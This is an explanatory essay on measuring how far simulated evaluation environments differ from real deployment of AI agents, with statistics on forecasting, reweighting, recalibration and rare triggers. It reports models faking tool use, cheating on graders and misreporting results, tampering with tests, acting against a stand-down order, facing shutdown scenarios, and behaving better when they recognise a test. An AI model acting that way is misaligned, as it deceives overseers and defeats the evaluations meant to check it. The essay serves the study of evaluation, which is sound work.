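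Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The first set didn't significantly beat either alternative. In the final analysis, the new forecasts beat rates estimated from the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes and do not consider the result confirmatory.

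The forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, leaving out business customers, conversations with attached files, and developers who use OpenAI's API.

### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a closer forecast of 11, about a third of the real rate.

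In absolute terms, the error is 0.03 percentage points. Even a certificate that TV is at most 0.001 would have allowed it.

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation generates replies differently from the live system (environment error) or because the recorded prefixes differ from those that the new model will face (prefix error). Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues separated the two errors by having it reply, in the simulation, to prefixes from its own conversations. Comparing these replies with its real ones isolates the environment error, and comparing them with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes isolates the prefix error.

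The prefix error was at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live system, and they have since fixed this. The fault removed only a few dozen cases from every 100,000 replies, so a judge reading individual replies would have had little chance of noticing it.

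The two errors can also cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the prefixes double it, the forecast is exactly right, but it may fail at the next release if only one of the errors changes. An evaluator who looks only at the total error can't distinguish cancelling errors from an accurate simulation.

The target environment also changes. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. A perfect copy of older traffic could therefore give a poor forecast, and Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations would have worked better.

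They also tried much older data from WildChat, whose users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so a detector could probably tell their conversations from recent ones. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were still wrong by a factor of only 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. Conversations that differ visibly from the target can therefore support a rough forecast, at least for chat.

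### Worse in the test than in real use

Models recognised the test in OpenAI's study of whether agents respect warnings, and the test did not predict their behaviour correctly. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models did worse in the test than in comparable real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. If the cases were well matched and the models and their settings were the same on both sides, these gaps mean that the total variation distance (TV) between what the models saw in the test and in the real situations was at least 0.10 to 0.37, ignoring sampling error.

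The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions, according to Infobae. Even so, OpenAI reports that models that scored better in the evaluation also tended to do better in real use.

Ranking models is easier than predicting their success rates, because an error that is the same for every model doesn't change their order. Here the errors differed by as much as 27 points between models, so a model with a small lead in the test could easily have the lower real success rate. For example, if one model scores 50% and another 45%, but the test underestimates them by 10 and 37 points, their real success rates are 60% and 82%.

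The models did much better when they correctly inferred the test's purpose, but the cases that misled them may also have been harder. To test whether the belief itself caused the behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

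If this holds more widely, how often a model recognises a test is a poor measure of how misleading the test is. An evaluator could halve that rate and still get the wrong answer if the model misjudges the test's purpose in the remaining runs where it suspects a test.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern for the language model Qwen3-32B on a set of safety prompts. When its reasoning described a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when its reasoning described the request as a test of its boundaries. A count of all mentions of testing would combine the two groups and hide this difference.

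Merely telling an agent that it is being tested sometimes changes its behaviour. *WARP* studies web-browsing agents that may encounter malicious instructions planted in a page. On one benchmark, a cue that the agent was under evaluation reduced the success rate of such attacks by 10.9 points, while neutral text of the same length did not. This may be because an agent that knows it is being tested can easily guess the test's purpose.

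The same ambiguity affects the experiment in which one added line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The line read "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The model could learn from it both that it was being tested and something about what the test measured, so the experiment doesn't show which of these reduced the cheating. The post's original title called the model very paranoid, but peralice changed it after a reader's comment cast doubt on that description.

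The post also offers more direct evidence about prediction. On a benchmark of planted opportunities to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, in about 30%. But peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a programming task with unintended flaws in its scoring, and the model exploited them. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that it has clearly improved only where the opportunity to cheat is easy to recognise. If so, the threefold difference between the models on planted tests mostly disappears elsewhere. The evidence is thin, since it includes only one task where the flaws weren't planted.

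The outcomes were also easy to misread. Fable 5.2 described its solutions with numbers that differed from the ones in its code. The descriptions looked honest, so peralice at first thought that the grader had wrongly accused the model of cheating. An evaluator who compared only the agent's final messages in the simulation and the target could have found perfect agreement and missed the cheating in both.

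### Measuring the error in outcomes

An evaluator can directly measure how far a simulator's outcomes are from real ones, but the average error isn't enough. An average error of 2 percentage points can mean that the simulator is off by 2 points everywhere, or that it is exactly right in 95% of situations and off by 40 points in the rest.

Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate the whole distribution of a simulator's errors. One application is language models that simulate survey respondents. Each simulated answer can sound coherent even when the overall share of each answer is badly wrong, and they give examples in which several models did worse than picking answers at random.

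Applied to a coding agent, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of scenarios, such as particular repair tasks, from the population that the simulation is meant to cover.
2. Run the agent several times in each scenario, both in the simulation and in the target.
3. For each scenario, compute a confidence interval for the agent's real success rate.
4. Record the largest difference between the simulated success rate and any value in that interval.
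5. Sort the recorded differences. The resulting quantile curve shows, for any share of scenarios, an error that this share does not exceed.

For example, suppose the agent succeeds in 30 of 50 real runs of one task and in 70% of the simulated runs. The observed error is 10 points. A 90% confidence interval for the real rate is about 49% to 71%, so the evaluator records an error of 21 points, the difference between 70% and the lower end of the interval.

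Some intervals will miss the true rate, so the evaluator has to read the curve at a slightly higher percentile. The error for 90% of scenarios is at the 91st percentile of the recorded differences with 90% intervals, and at the 95th with 50% intervals. Higher confidence reduces this adjustment but widens the intervals, so Lin and colleagues suggest using it for scenarios with more real data.

The guarantee also corrects for the limited number of scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios and 90% intervals, the formula subtracts about 21 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the error that nominally covers 95% of scenarios is guaranteed to cover only about 74%. With 10,000 scenarios, the correction is still about 7 points. The correction allows for the worst case, so the curve is probably more accurate in practice than the guarantee implies.

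The method needs at least two real outcomes per scenario. With only one, an agent that succeeds half the time in every scenario can't be distinguished from one that always succeeds in half the scenarios and always fails in the others. This seriously limits the method's use on recorded coding sessions, because the same situation rarely occurs twice. Lin and colleagues suggest pooling similar scenarios, but the curve then describes errors for groups of scenarios and can hide large errors within a group.

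#### Correcting a simulation with paired trials

If real runs are expensive, a few of them can correct the results of many more simulated ones. For example, an engineer might run 100 real trials of a robot arm picking up a cup from various starting positions, then repeat each one in the simulation from the same position. Suppose that in 68 pairs the arm succeeds in both trials, in 11 only in the simulation, in 2 only in reality, and in 19 in neither. Its success rate is then 79% in the simulation and 70% in reality, a difference of 9 points.

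The engineer runs 10,000 more simulated trials, and the robot succeeds in 80% of them. Subtracting the 9 points gives an estimate of 71% for the real success rate, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The 100 real trials alone would have given 70%, with a margin of about 9 points. The engineer would need about 170 real trials to reduce that margin to 7 points without the simulation.

This correction works even if the simulation looks nothing like the real kitchen. Its usefulness depends on whether the simulated robot fails from the same starting positions as the real one. If the simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, the margin would be about 12 points, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulation. A simulator can therefore have exactly the right average success rate and still not help the engineer.

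The paired trials have to be a representative sample of the target environment, with the same robot software running in simulation and in reality. They also require real runs of the agent under test, which are easy to get for a robot that might drop a cup. For an unreleased coding agent that might delete someone's files, an evaluator usually has to rely on older agents' errors and assume that the new agent's will be similar.

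### Fitness for a declared use

An outcome check tests a simulator's predictions only for the outcomes the evaluator compares, whereas a total variation (TV) certificate covers every behaviour. Outcome checks are much easier to pass, but the evaluator has to say in advance what the simulation is for.

A useful declaration names the agents, the range of tasks, the behaviour to predict, and the largest acceptable error. For instance, a developer might declare that a simulated repository is for predicting how often coding agents repair bugs in small Python projects, to within five percentage points. An equivalence test on the success rates can check that claim. If a colleague later uses the same repository to estimate how often agents delete files without permission, the earlier test is no evidence that the estimate is right.

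Even when a model believes a test is real, its behaviour in the test can mislead an evaluator about a use that the test doesn't represent. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this an evaluation-deployment mismatch. In its example, a model designs and implements a company's security infrastructure in a convincing test, but the developer later deploys it in a different cybersecurity setting. The model may behave differently there because the work is different, so making the same test more realistic wouldn't help.

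The declared use should also cover more than one agent, because a simulator can match a single agent's success rate by accident, as the prompted simulator of the household game ALFWorld did. A simulator that lets almost every agent succeed will look accurate for a strong agent but overestimate a weak one's success rate. Testing agents of different abilities or comparing outcomes task by task would expose this.

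A developer can record its forecasts and their errors over a series of releases, as Williams and colleagues have begun to do. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is also starting to track the gap between evaluation and production. The errors on past releases are a reasonable guide to the error on the next one, provided that the next model resembles its predecessors. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the forecasts would hold after an abrupt change in what a model can do, such as access to new tools.

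## Recalibrating an environment that fails

Recalibration means changing a simulated environment after it fails a check so that it comes closer to its target. The evaluator identifies which responses showed that the environment was simulated, changes the simulator, and repeats the check on reference data not used in the diagnosis or repair. Dividing the reference data before the first check helps, with one part used to find and fix faults and another that nobody examines until the simulator seems ready.

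### Finding the cause

A single score for the whole environment doesn't tell an engineer what to fix, but a breakdown by type of step often does. Suppose a classifier compares simulated and real responses to the same prefixes and commands, with these made-up results:

| Type of command | Share of steps | Classifier's advantage | Share × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 70% | 0.02 | 0.014 |
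| Running tests | 25% | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Network requests | 5% | 0.40 | 0.020 |

Both sides contain the same commands, so the advantage over all steps is the sum of the last column, 0.049. Network requests contribute the most, even though they are the rarest.

A language-model judge can also describe the fault in words. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 judge simulated coding sessions against real ones, and a second model counted how often the judge's reasoning cited each of four signs in the cases it judged correctly. After they gave the auditor real prompts and code to work with, the judge less often cited overly clean transcripts, unrealistic user behavior or artificial pressure on the agent. But it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a richer environment was harder for the auditor to keep track of.

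The sign that a judge cites, or that an engineer notices first, may not be what separates the two sets, so the evaluator can remove it from both and see whether the detector gets worse. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) reports a test of this kind on benchmarks in which language models diagnose patients. Their case descriptions usually come from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis, so the builders filter out texts that name it. Four language models diagnosed 39.7% of 1,053 patients correctly from benchmark-style summaries, but only 25.4% from information recorded before or on arrival. Deleting every diagnosis term from both versions lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on each, and the gap stayed between 14 and 15 points. The remaining clues were mostly descriptions of symptoms, such as "melena" (black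 stools caused by internal bleeding). Some of the gap may be legitimate, because a doctor could have learned of these symptoms at the bedside.

How the evaluator removes a sign also matters. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder instead of deleting them, a text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the placeholders showed where and how often the text had named the diagnosis.

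Some faults occur only in situations missing from the reference data. To find these, Dann and colleagues train a policy whose reward is an estimate of the simulator's error at each step. The policy learns to reach situations that the simulator predicts badly, and the researchers collect real data there for the next repair. In continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for a policy's score. For a coding agent, an engineer could instruct a language model to search for commands that produce implausible responses in the simulator, then run the same commands in a disposable copy of the repository.

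### Refitting parameters

If a simulator has explicit settings, an engineer can often fix a fault by changing one of them. For example, if simulated commands time out 2% of the time and real ones 10%, the engineer can raise the simulator's timeout rate. This corrects the measured difference but may not correct any others.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) is an example of partial success. Canale built a generator of simulated computer logs, modelled on Google's published infrastructure, to compare systems that detect attacks. Its default version simulates 200 employees and produces about 415,000 events a day. Canale calibrated the task scheduler against a public record of a Google cluster from 2011. Afterwards, the distribution of task outcomes, such as finished or failed, was within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.036 of the real one, and the distribution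 of task priorities was within 0.105.

But the simulated employees were much too similar in how active they were. The Gini coefficient of their activity, which is 0 when everyone is equally active and approaches 1 when one person does almost everything, was 0.05. In the datasets that Canale used for comparison, one of which is itself synthetic, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.70. A setting that makes employees more varied raised the coefficient to 0.39, the same as for web requests in the synthetic dataset. However, very different distributions can have the same Gini coefficient. Other faults also remained, including weekend activity that was still about 12% of the weekday level, compared with 5% in those web requests.

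Whether a remaining fault matters depends on the declared use. When Canale repeated the comparison with more varied employees, the ranking of the detection systems held, so the employees' uniformity had little effect on it. But the systems' absolute performance was worse on a real log of computer logins, where they detected intruders within the permitted number of false alarms only once. Canale attributes much of the difference to record-keeping, because the simulation logs every system, while the real data came from a single source.

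A language model that writes responses has no timeout setting to adjust, but engineers can refit it by training it on recordings. Zhu and colleagues compared trained and prompted simulators of laboratory results. They measured how much of the above-chance diagnostic information in real results a classifier could recover from simulated results. Results from a trained model with 7 billion parameters retained 72% of this information, compared with 27% for a prompted model with 72 billion. The figures were 76% and 62% with a more flexible classifier. Training seems to have helped more than size, though the margin depends heavily on the classifier, and the comparison covers only open models.

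### Reweighting simulated runs

An engineer who can't change the simulator may still be able to correct its results by giving more weight to outcomes it produces too rarely and less to those it produces too often.

Let P(x) and Q(x) again be the probabilities of an outcome x in the simulated and target environments. Train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated and real items to output the probability s(x) that an item is simulated. Among items identical to x, the simulated share is P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), so this is what an ideal classifier outputs. The odds that x is real are then

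(1 − s(x))/s(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

The evaluator uses these odds as the weight w(x). If b(x) is the probability of some behaviour after x, the weighted average of b(x) over simulated data is the sum of P(x) × w(x) × b(x). P(x) cancels, leaving the sum of Q(x) × b(x), which is the behaviour's real rate. If the training set contains *k* simulated items for every real one, the evaluator multiplies the odds by *k*.

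In the earlier example, test runs pass, fail or time out with probabilities 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 in simulation, and 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in the real environment. The weights are 0.875, 1.11 and 5. Suppose the agent deletes a lock file after 30% of timeouts and never otherwise. It then deletes the file in 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6% of simulated runs, and the weight of 5 corrects this to the real rate of 3%.

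Particle physicists use weights like these because their simulations of collisions are good but imperfect. Traditionally, they sort events into bins by one or two measured quantities and weight each simulated event by the ratio of real to simulated events in its bin. With many quantities, most bins are empty. In 2016 Alex Rogozhnikov used decision trees to find the regions where simulated and real events differ most, and adjusted the weights there. In 2019 Anders Andreassen and Benjamin Nachman trained a neural network to tell two sets of simulated collisions apart and converted its odds into weights for whole events, without binning. They also used the network to refit the simulator by searching for the parameter values that best reproduced the other set. Physicists often learn weights from a common particle decay and apply them to a rarer one, which assumes that the simulation's errors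 are the same for both.

The same transfer is possible between agents. A run's weight is the product of the weights of the environment's individual responses, because the agent's action probabilities cancel. An evaluator can therefore learn these weights from an older agent's data and apply them to a new agent's runs, as long as the new agent stays in situations that those data cover.

Reweighting fails when the simulator never produces something that happens in the target, such as a timeout, because weights only change how much existing samples count. It also fails when every simulated response contains a giveaway that real ones lack. An ideal classifier then gives each simulated response zero probability of being real, so all the weights are zero.

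Large weights also reduce the effective number of runs. If the average weight is 1, this is roughly the actual number divided by the average squared weight. In the example, the average squared weight is 1.33, so 1,000 test commands are equivalent to about 750 unweighted ones. If each run contains 20 such commands with independent outcomes, the average squared weight of a run is 1.33 to the 20th power, or about 320, so 1,000 runs are equivalent to about three.

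In practice, classifier errors distort the weights. An item that is simulated with probability 2% should get a weight of 49, but a classifier that outputs 1% gives it a weight of 99. If the classifier sees only a summary of each item, the weights correct only for differences in that summary. The evaluator can check the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish the reweighted simulated items from unused real ones.

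### Supplying missing information

A simulator that has never seen the repository can only guess what a file contains. Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's tool simulator four sources of information:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the recorded response to an identical command and adapt the response to a similar one
- the codebase as it was at the time, in a container where it could run commands that need no network
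- a searchable database of commands and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then received the shared prefix and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order. The realism win rate was 11.6% with none of the four sources and 49.5% with all four. AI agents also revised the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge stricter.

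If the two items in each pair are independent, the earlier conversion from pair accuracy gives a lower bound on TV that fell from 0.52 to 0.005. A better judge would probably find a larger difference, because GPT-5.4 wrote the real continuations and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones, and two different models are unlikely to write identically.

Copying may explain part of the improvement. When the agent issues a recorded command, the simulator can return an exact copy of the recorded response, which no judge can distinguish from the original. This legitimately repairs the simulator for that command but provides little evidence about commands missing from the recording. Williams and colleagues note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. An evaluator should therefore report the win rate separately for steps with and without a recorded match.

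Extra information can also mislead the simulator. If the original session shows the tests passing after a repair, the simulator may report a pass even though the new agent never made the repair. Zhu and colleagues measured a similar effect using normal laboratory results from patients whose disease usually produces abnormal ones. A prompted simulator changed 39% of these normal results to the typical abnormal value when given only the patient's sex and main complaint, and 61% when also given the later history and the diagnosis.

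Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor, which normally invents the entire environment, a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index for finding suitable ones. In five scenarios, the audited agent had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but no correct code could pass one of them. Over 50 audits of Sonnet 4.5, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, which lowers the bound on TV from 0.70 to 0.19. Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests about as often as before, so the unrealistic environment had apparently not distorted the result much for this model and task.

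The library helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In one scenario, an agent learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With the library alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library then raised it only to 19.3%.

Repairing one part of a transcript may also leave the whole just as easy to recognise. When the auditor had help writing realistic user messages, the win rate for first messages alone rose from 23% to 47%, but complete transcripts were no harder to recognise. For those, the judge mostly cited the harmful scenarios and the unnatural way conversations escalated, which better wording does not change.

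An evaluator can also replace a simulated part with the real one. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the model under test inside an actual coding program, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so the system prompt, tools and automatic reminders were real. The auditor still wrote the user's messages and the tool responses. On coding scenarios, the win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The stronger judges could presumably still recognize the simulation from the parts the auditor wrote.

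### Filtering and refining outputs

Instead of improving the simulator, an evaluator can reject or revise what it writes. A filter scores each output and asks for a new version if the score is too low. In September 2026 Ahlqvist and colleagues introduced a more thorough method called critique refinement:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool response.
2. A copy of the model under test explains how to make the draft look more like real deployment.
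3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of this, and the four winners then competed in a knockout tournament. The researchers ran it on up to 149 scenarios for each model:

| Model under test | Win rate before | Win rate after | TV at least, before | TV at least, after |
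|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The real transcripts were about other tasks, so some of the remaining distance comes from the difference in topic. But the judges still recognised most of the refined audits. The method is also expensive, costing about as much as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235.

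Repeated criticism worked much better than extra drafts. With Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision on a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while picking the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. This makes sense because a critic can identify a specific fault for the auditor to remove, whereas a new draft may repeat it.

The revisions also changed what the audits tested. Realism often conflicts with an audit's purpose, because the most realistic next message may be one that never presents the temptation. A judge scored how closely each audit followed its scenario on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's specific goal in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The win rate still rose in audits that followed their scenario about as closely as before, so drifting from the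 scenario doesn't explain the whole gain.

In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the original audit, it found falsified reports and alerted the regulator despite an order to stand down. In the refined audit, nobody gave it such an order and the plant manager remained reachable, and it raised a single authorised alert. The refined audit had removed the situation that provoked the drastic action, so the scores alone don't show that GPT-5.5 behaves better when it believes the situation is real. After each repair, the evaluator should check that the environment still contains the event that the test is about.

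Filtering by the agent's own remarks is even riskier, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Kissane and colleagues instructed an auditor to rewrite its message whenever the model under test said it might be in a test. Such remarks became rarer in the final transcripts, but the researchers abandoned the approach.

### Overfitting to the check

A 5% error rate applies to a single check of one simulator, chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose an engineer produces eight versions, all outside the tolerance, and checks each on fresh data. Each version has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 34%.

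Reusing the same data is worse, because the repairs can fit the sample instead of the target. In the extreme case, a simulator that replays stored reference sessions will match them perfectly but may respond wrongly to everything else.

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured a mild form of this. They let the auditor make several attempts at each audit and selected the one with the highest win rate. They computed its win rate on the comparisons used to select it, and also averaged over many splits in which half of the comparisons selected the attempt and the other half scored it:

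| Model under test | Ordinary audit | Best attempt, same comparisons | Best attempt, unused comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

For Sonnet 4.6, about half of the apparent gain survived. For Opus 4.8, all of it was luck.

Repairs can also fool the detector while making the simulator less accurate. Suppose a judge believes that simulations are too clean. Shown one real and one simulated session, it picks the one with a timeout as real, and guesses if both or neither have one. If 2% of simulated sessions and 10% of real ones contain a timeout, the simulator's win rate is 46%. Raising the simulated rate to 30% lifts the win rate to 60%, so the judge now picks the simulated session more often than the real one, but the TV between the timeout rates has grown from 0.08 to 0.20.

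Critique refinement carries some of this risk because copies of the same model criticise the drafts, select among them and judge the final transcripts, though the gains persisted in initial experiments with other judges. OpenAI's alternating rounds offer partial protection because the judge improved along with the simulator, but both relied on GPT-5.4. Testing on unused sessions with a judge from another developer would show how much of the improvement is specific to GPT-5.4. Alternation can also fail to converge, as it did in the work on realistic user messages, where researchers trained a generator and a detector against each other and updated both after every batch.

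An evaluator can restore the stated error rate by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the permitted error among them. With eight attempts and a total of 5%, each attempt gets 0.625%. For the certificate on category frequencies with 10,000 independent items on each side, this raises the margin only from 0.017 to 0.023.

Each attempt should ideally use new reference data. If these are scarce, the evaluator can seal one set and reuse it for all eight checks, provided that the engineers learn only whether each version passed. Because they stop at the first pass, all they know about the sealed data when they design a later version is that the earlier ones failed. The sealed data therefore affect how many of the eight versions they build, but not the designs, so the error rates add up to at most 5%. Once an engineer reads a sealed transcript to find out what went wrong, this argument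 no longer holds and the next check needs new data. The betting tests described earlier also need new data at that point, because they allow repeated looks at one simulator but not repairs based on those looks.

After each repair, the evaluator should also retrain the classifiers on output from the new version, since the old ones learned to recognise faults that may be gone. The evaluator may want to keep at least one judge that nobody uses during repairs.

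### Recording each attempt

A reader can judge a final pass only if they know how many failures came before it. Zhu and colleagues kept a record that evaluators could adapt for this purpose, although they were revising an audit rather than repairing a simulator. They suspected that simulators given a patient's diagnosis leak it into laboratory results. Before each run, they wrote down the hypothesis, the main measure, the decision rule and what they would do if the result did not meet the rule. They also recorded the reason for every revision before the next run.

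| Stage | What changed | Main condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained simulator | Simulated results at least 2 points more predictive of the diagnosis than real ones | 8.0 points less predictive |
| 2 | Prompted simulator | Supplying the diagnosis adds at least 2 points | Added 0.7 points |
| 3 | New way of generating results, new classifier, new control | Simulated results more predictive than both real results and the control | Less predictive than real results |
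| 4 | Three tests with a shared error rate of 5% | Statistical significance after correction | None significant |
| 5 | Replication of the case-description finding on other patients | Both gaps significant and at least 5 points | 11.1 and 18.1 points |

Zhu and colleagues found the effect of the case descriptions while exploring, after the simulator tests had failed, so it needed checking on unused data. In the last stage, on 1,091 other patients, the gap was 11.1 points for summaries, compared with 14.2 before, and 18.1 points for full histories, compared with 19.8. Both sets of patients came from the same hospital database, so the replication doesn't show that the effect occurs elsewhere.

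The record also shows choices that look less good in hindsight. The researchers had said the third stage would be the last test of its hypothesis, but one of the fourth stage's three tests made a very similar comparison with a larger simulator. Another used a badly chosen measure, the average probability that a classifier assigns to the correct diagnosis. Because one classifier was much less confident than the other, this measure showed no difference between two kinds of text, even though accuracy differed by 13.4 points. The researchers reported the test as failed, as their rule required, and gave the difference in accuracy as a secondary result.

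Williams and colleagues did something similar for their GPT-5.4 forecasts, publishing the results of each version side by side. In the comparison with the Challenging Prompts, the p-value fell from 0.135 to 0.006 when they improved the simulation, then rose to 0.047 in the final, corrected analysis. A reader who saw only the 0.006 would have been much too confident in the improved simulation.

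## Rare events and cues that sampling cannot exclude

If an event never appears in n independent trajectories, its true rate could still be about 3/n. An event with rate p is absent from all n trajectories with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

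### What a clean record allows

Suppose the server never sends a particular warning in 10,000 recorded coding sessions. The warning could still occur in 3 of every 10,000 sessions, or about 3,000 times in ten million deployed runs. Nothing in the recordings would lead a simulator built from them to produce the warning, so an agent that reacts badly to it could do so thousands of times in deployment without the test ever showing it.

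The same arithmetic applies to the agent's behaviour, even in a perfect simulation:

| Clean trajectories | Upper 95% bound on the rate | Events this allows in ten million runs | Chance of missing a one-in-10,000 event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 | 94.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | 0.005% |

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one event is expected in a deployment of ten million runs, the evaluator would need 30 million runs without an event, three times as many as in the deployment.

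These figures hold only if the trajectories are independent. If the 10,000 sessions come from 200 repositories, and the warning depends on how a repository's server is configured, then n is effectively 200 and the warning could affect 1.5% of repositories.

A certificate for total variation distance (TV) is even less help with rare events. A TV of 0.001 per trajectory allows a behaviour that never occurs in simulation to occur 10,000 times in ten million runs of the target. Limiting this to one occurrence would require a TV of 0.0000001. With the certificate for category frequencies, reducing the sampling margin alone to that size would require about 300 trillion items on each side, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

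Total variation distance (TV) also does not measure how severe an event is. If one incident can cost $10 million, a TV of 0.001 allows the expected cost per run to differ by $10,000 between simulation and deployment.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Evaluators can sometimes estimate a rare behaviour's rate without waiting for it to occur. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five language models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most predictable answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness.

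One way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers is to alter its internal activations so that such answers become more common, then reweight the answers to correct for the change, much as an evaluator can reweight simulated runs. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

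Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test request is to produce a rare behaviour, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

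Both methods make better use of the requests the evaluator has. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. If a cue that never appears in the test triggers the behaviour, the fitted curve contains no information about it.

### Triggers that are rare in the test and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a minimum error for an evaluator who sees a model's outputs but not its internals. The theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, called triggers. It uses four quantities:

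- ε is an upper limit on the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is a lower limit on the probability that a deployment input is a trigger.
- L is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and on other inputs, where losses range from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of test inputs.

However the evaluator estimates the average loss in deployment, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

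(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, the test contains no trigger, and the evaluator then cannot tell which model produced the observations. Any estimate therefore applies equally to both models, although their true losses differ by at least δL. The errors for the two models must sum to at least δL, so their average is at least δL/2. Srivastava's bound has δL/4 in place of δL/2, so it is correct but could be twice as large.

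Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and 5% of deployment inputs, and L is 1. With 1,000 test inputs, Srivastava's bound is 1.1 percentage points and the tighter bound is 2.3. With 100,000 test inputs, both are close to zero, because the test almost certainly contains a trigger.

This does not require deception. In one of Srivastava's examples, developers test a self-driving car mostly in good weather and then sell it to someone who lives in a snowy region.

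The theorem assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that the evaluator has no data from deployment, and that the unsafe model is indistinguishable from the safe one except on triggers. Srivastava acknowledges that such models are worst cases and that the result does not imply that ordinary training produces them. The paper also assumes that the two models' outputs never overlap on triggers, but the bound holds without this assumption, since a smaller difference would be harder to detect.

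A TV certificate narrows the range of cases the theorem covers, because it limits how much more common triggers can be in deployment than in the test. Certifying a TV of at most 0.03 rules out the 5% in the example, but triggers could still appear in almost 3% of deployed runs, or almost 300,000 in ten million.

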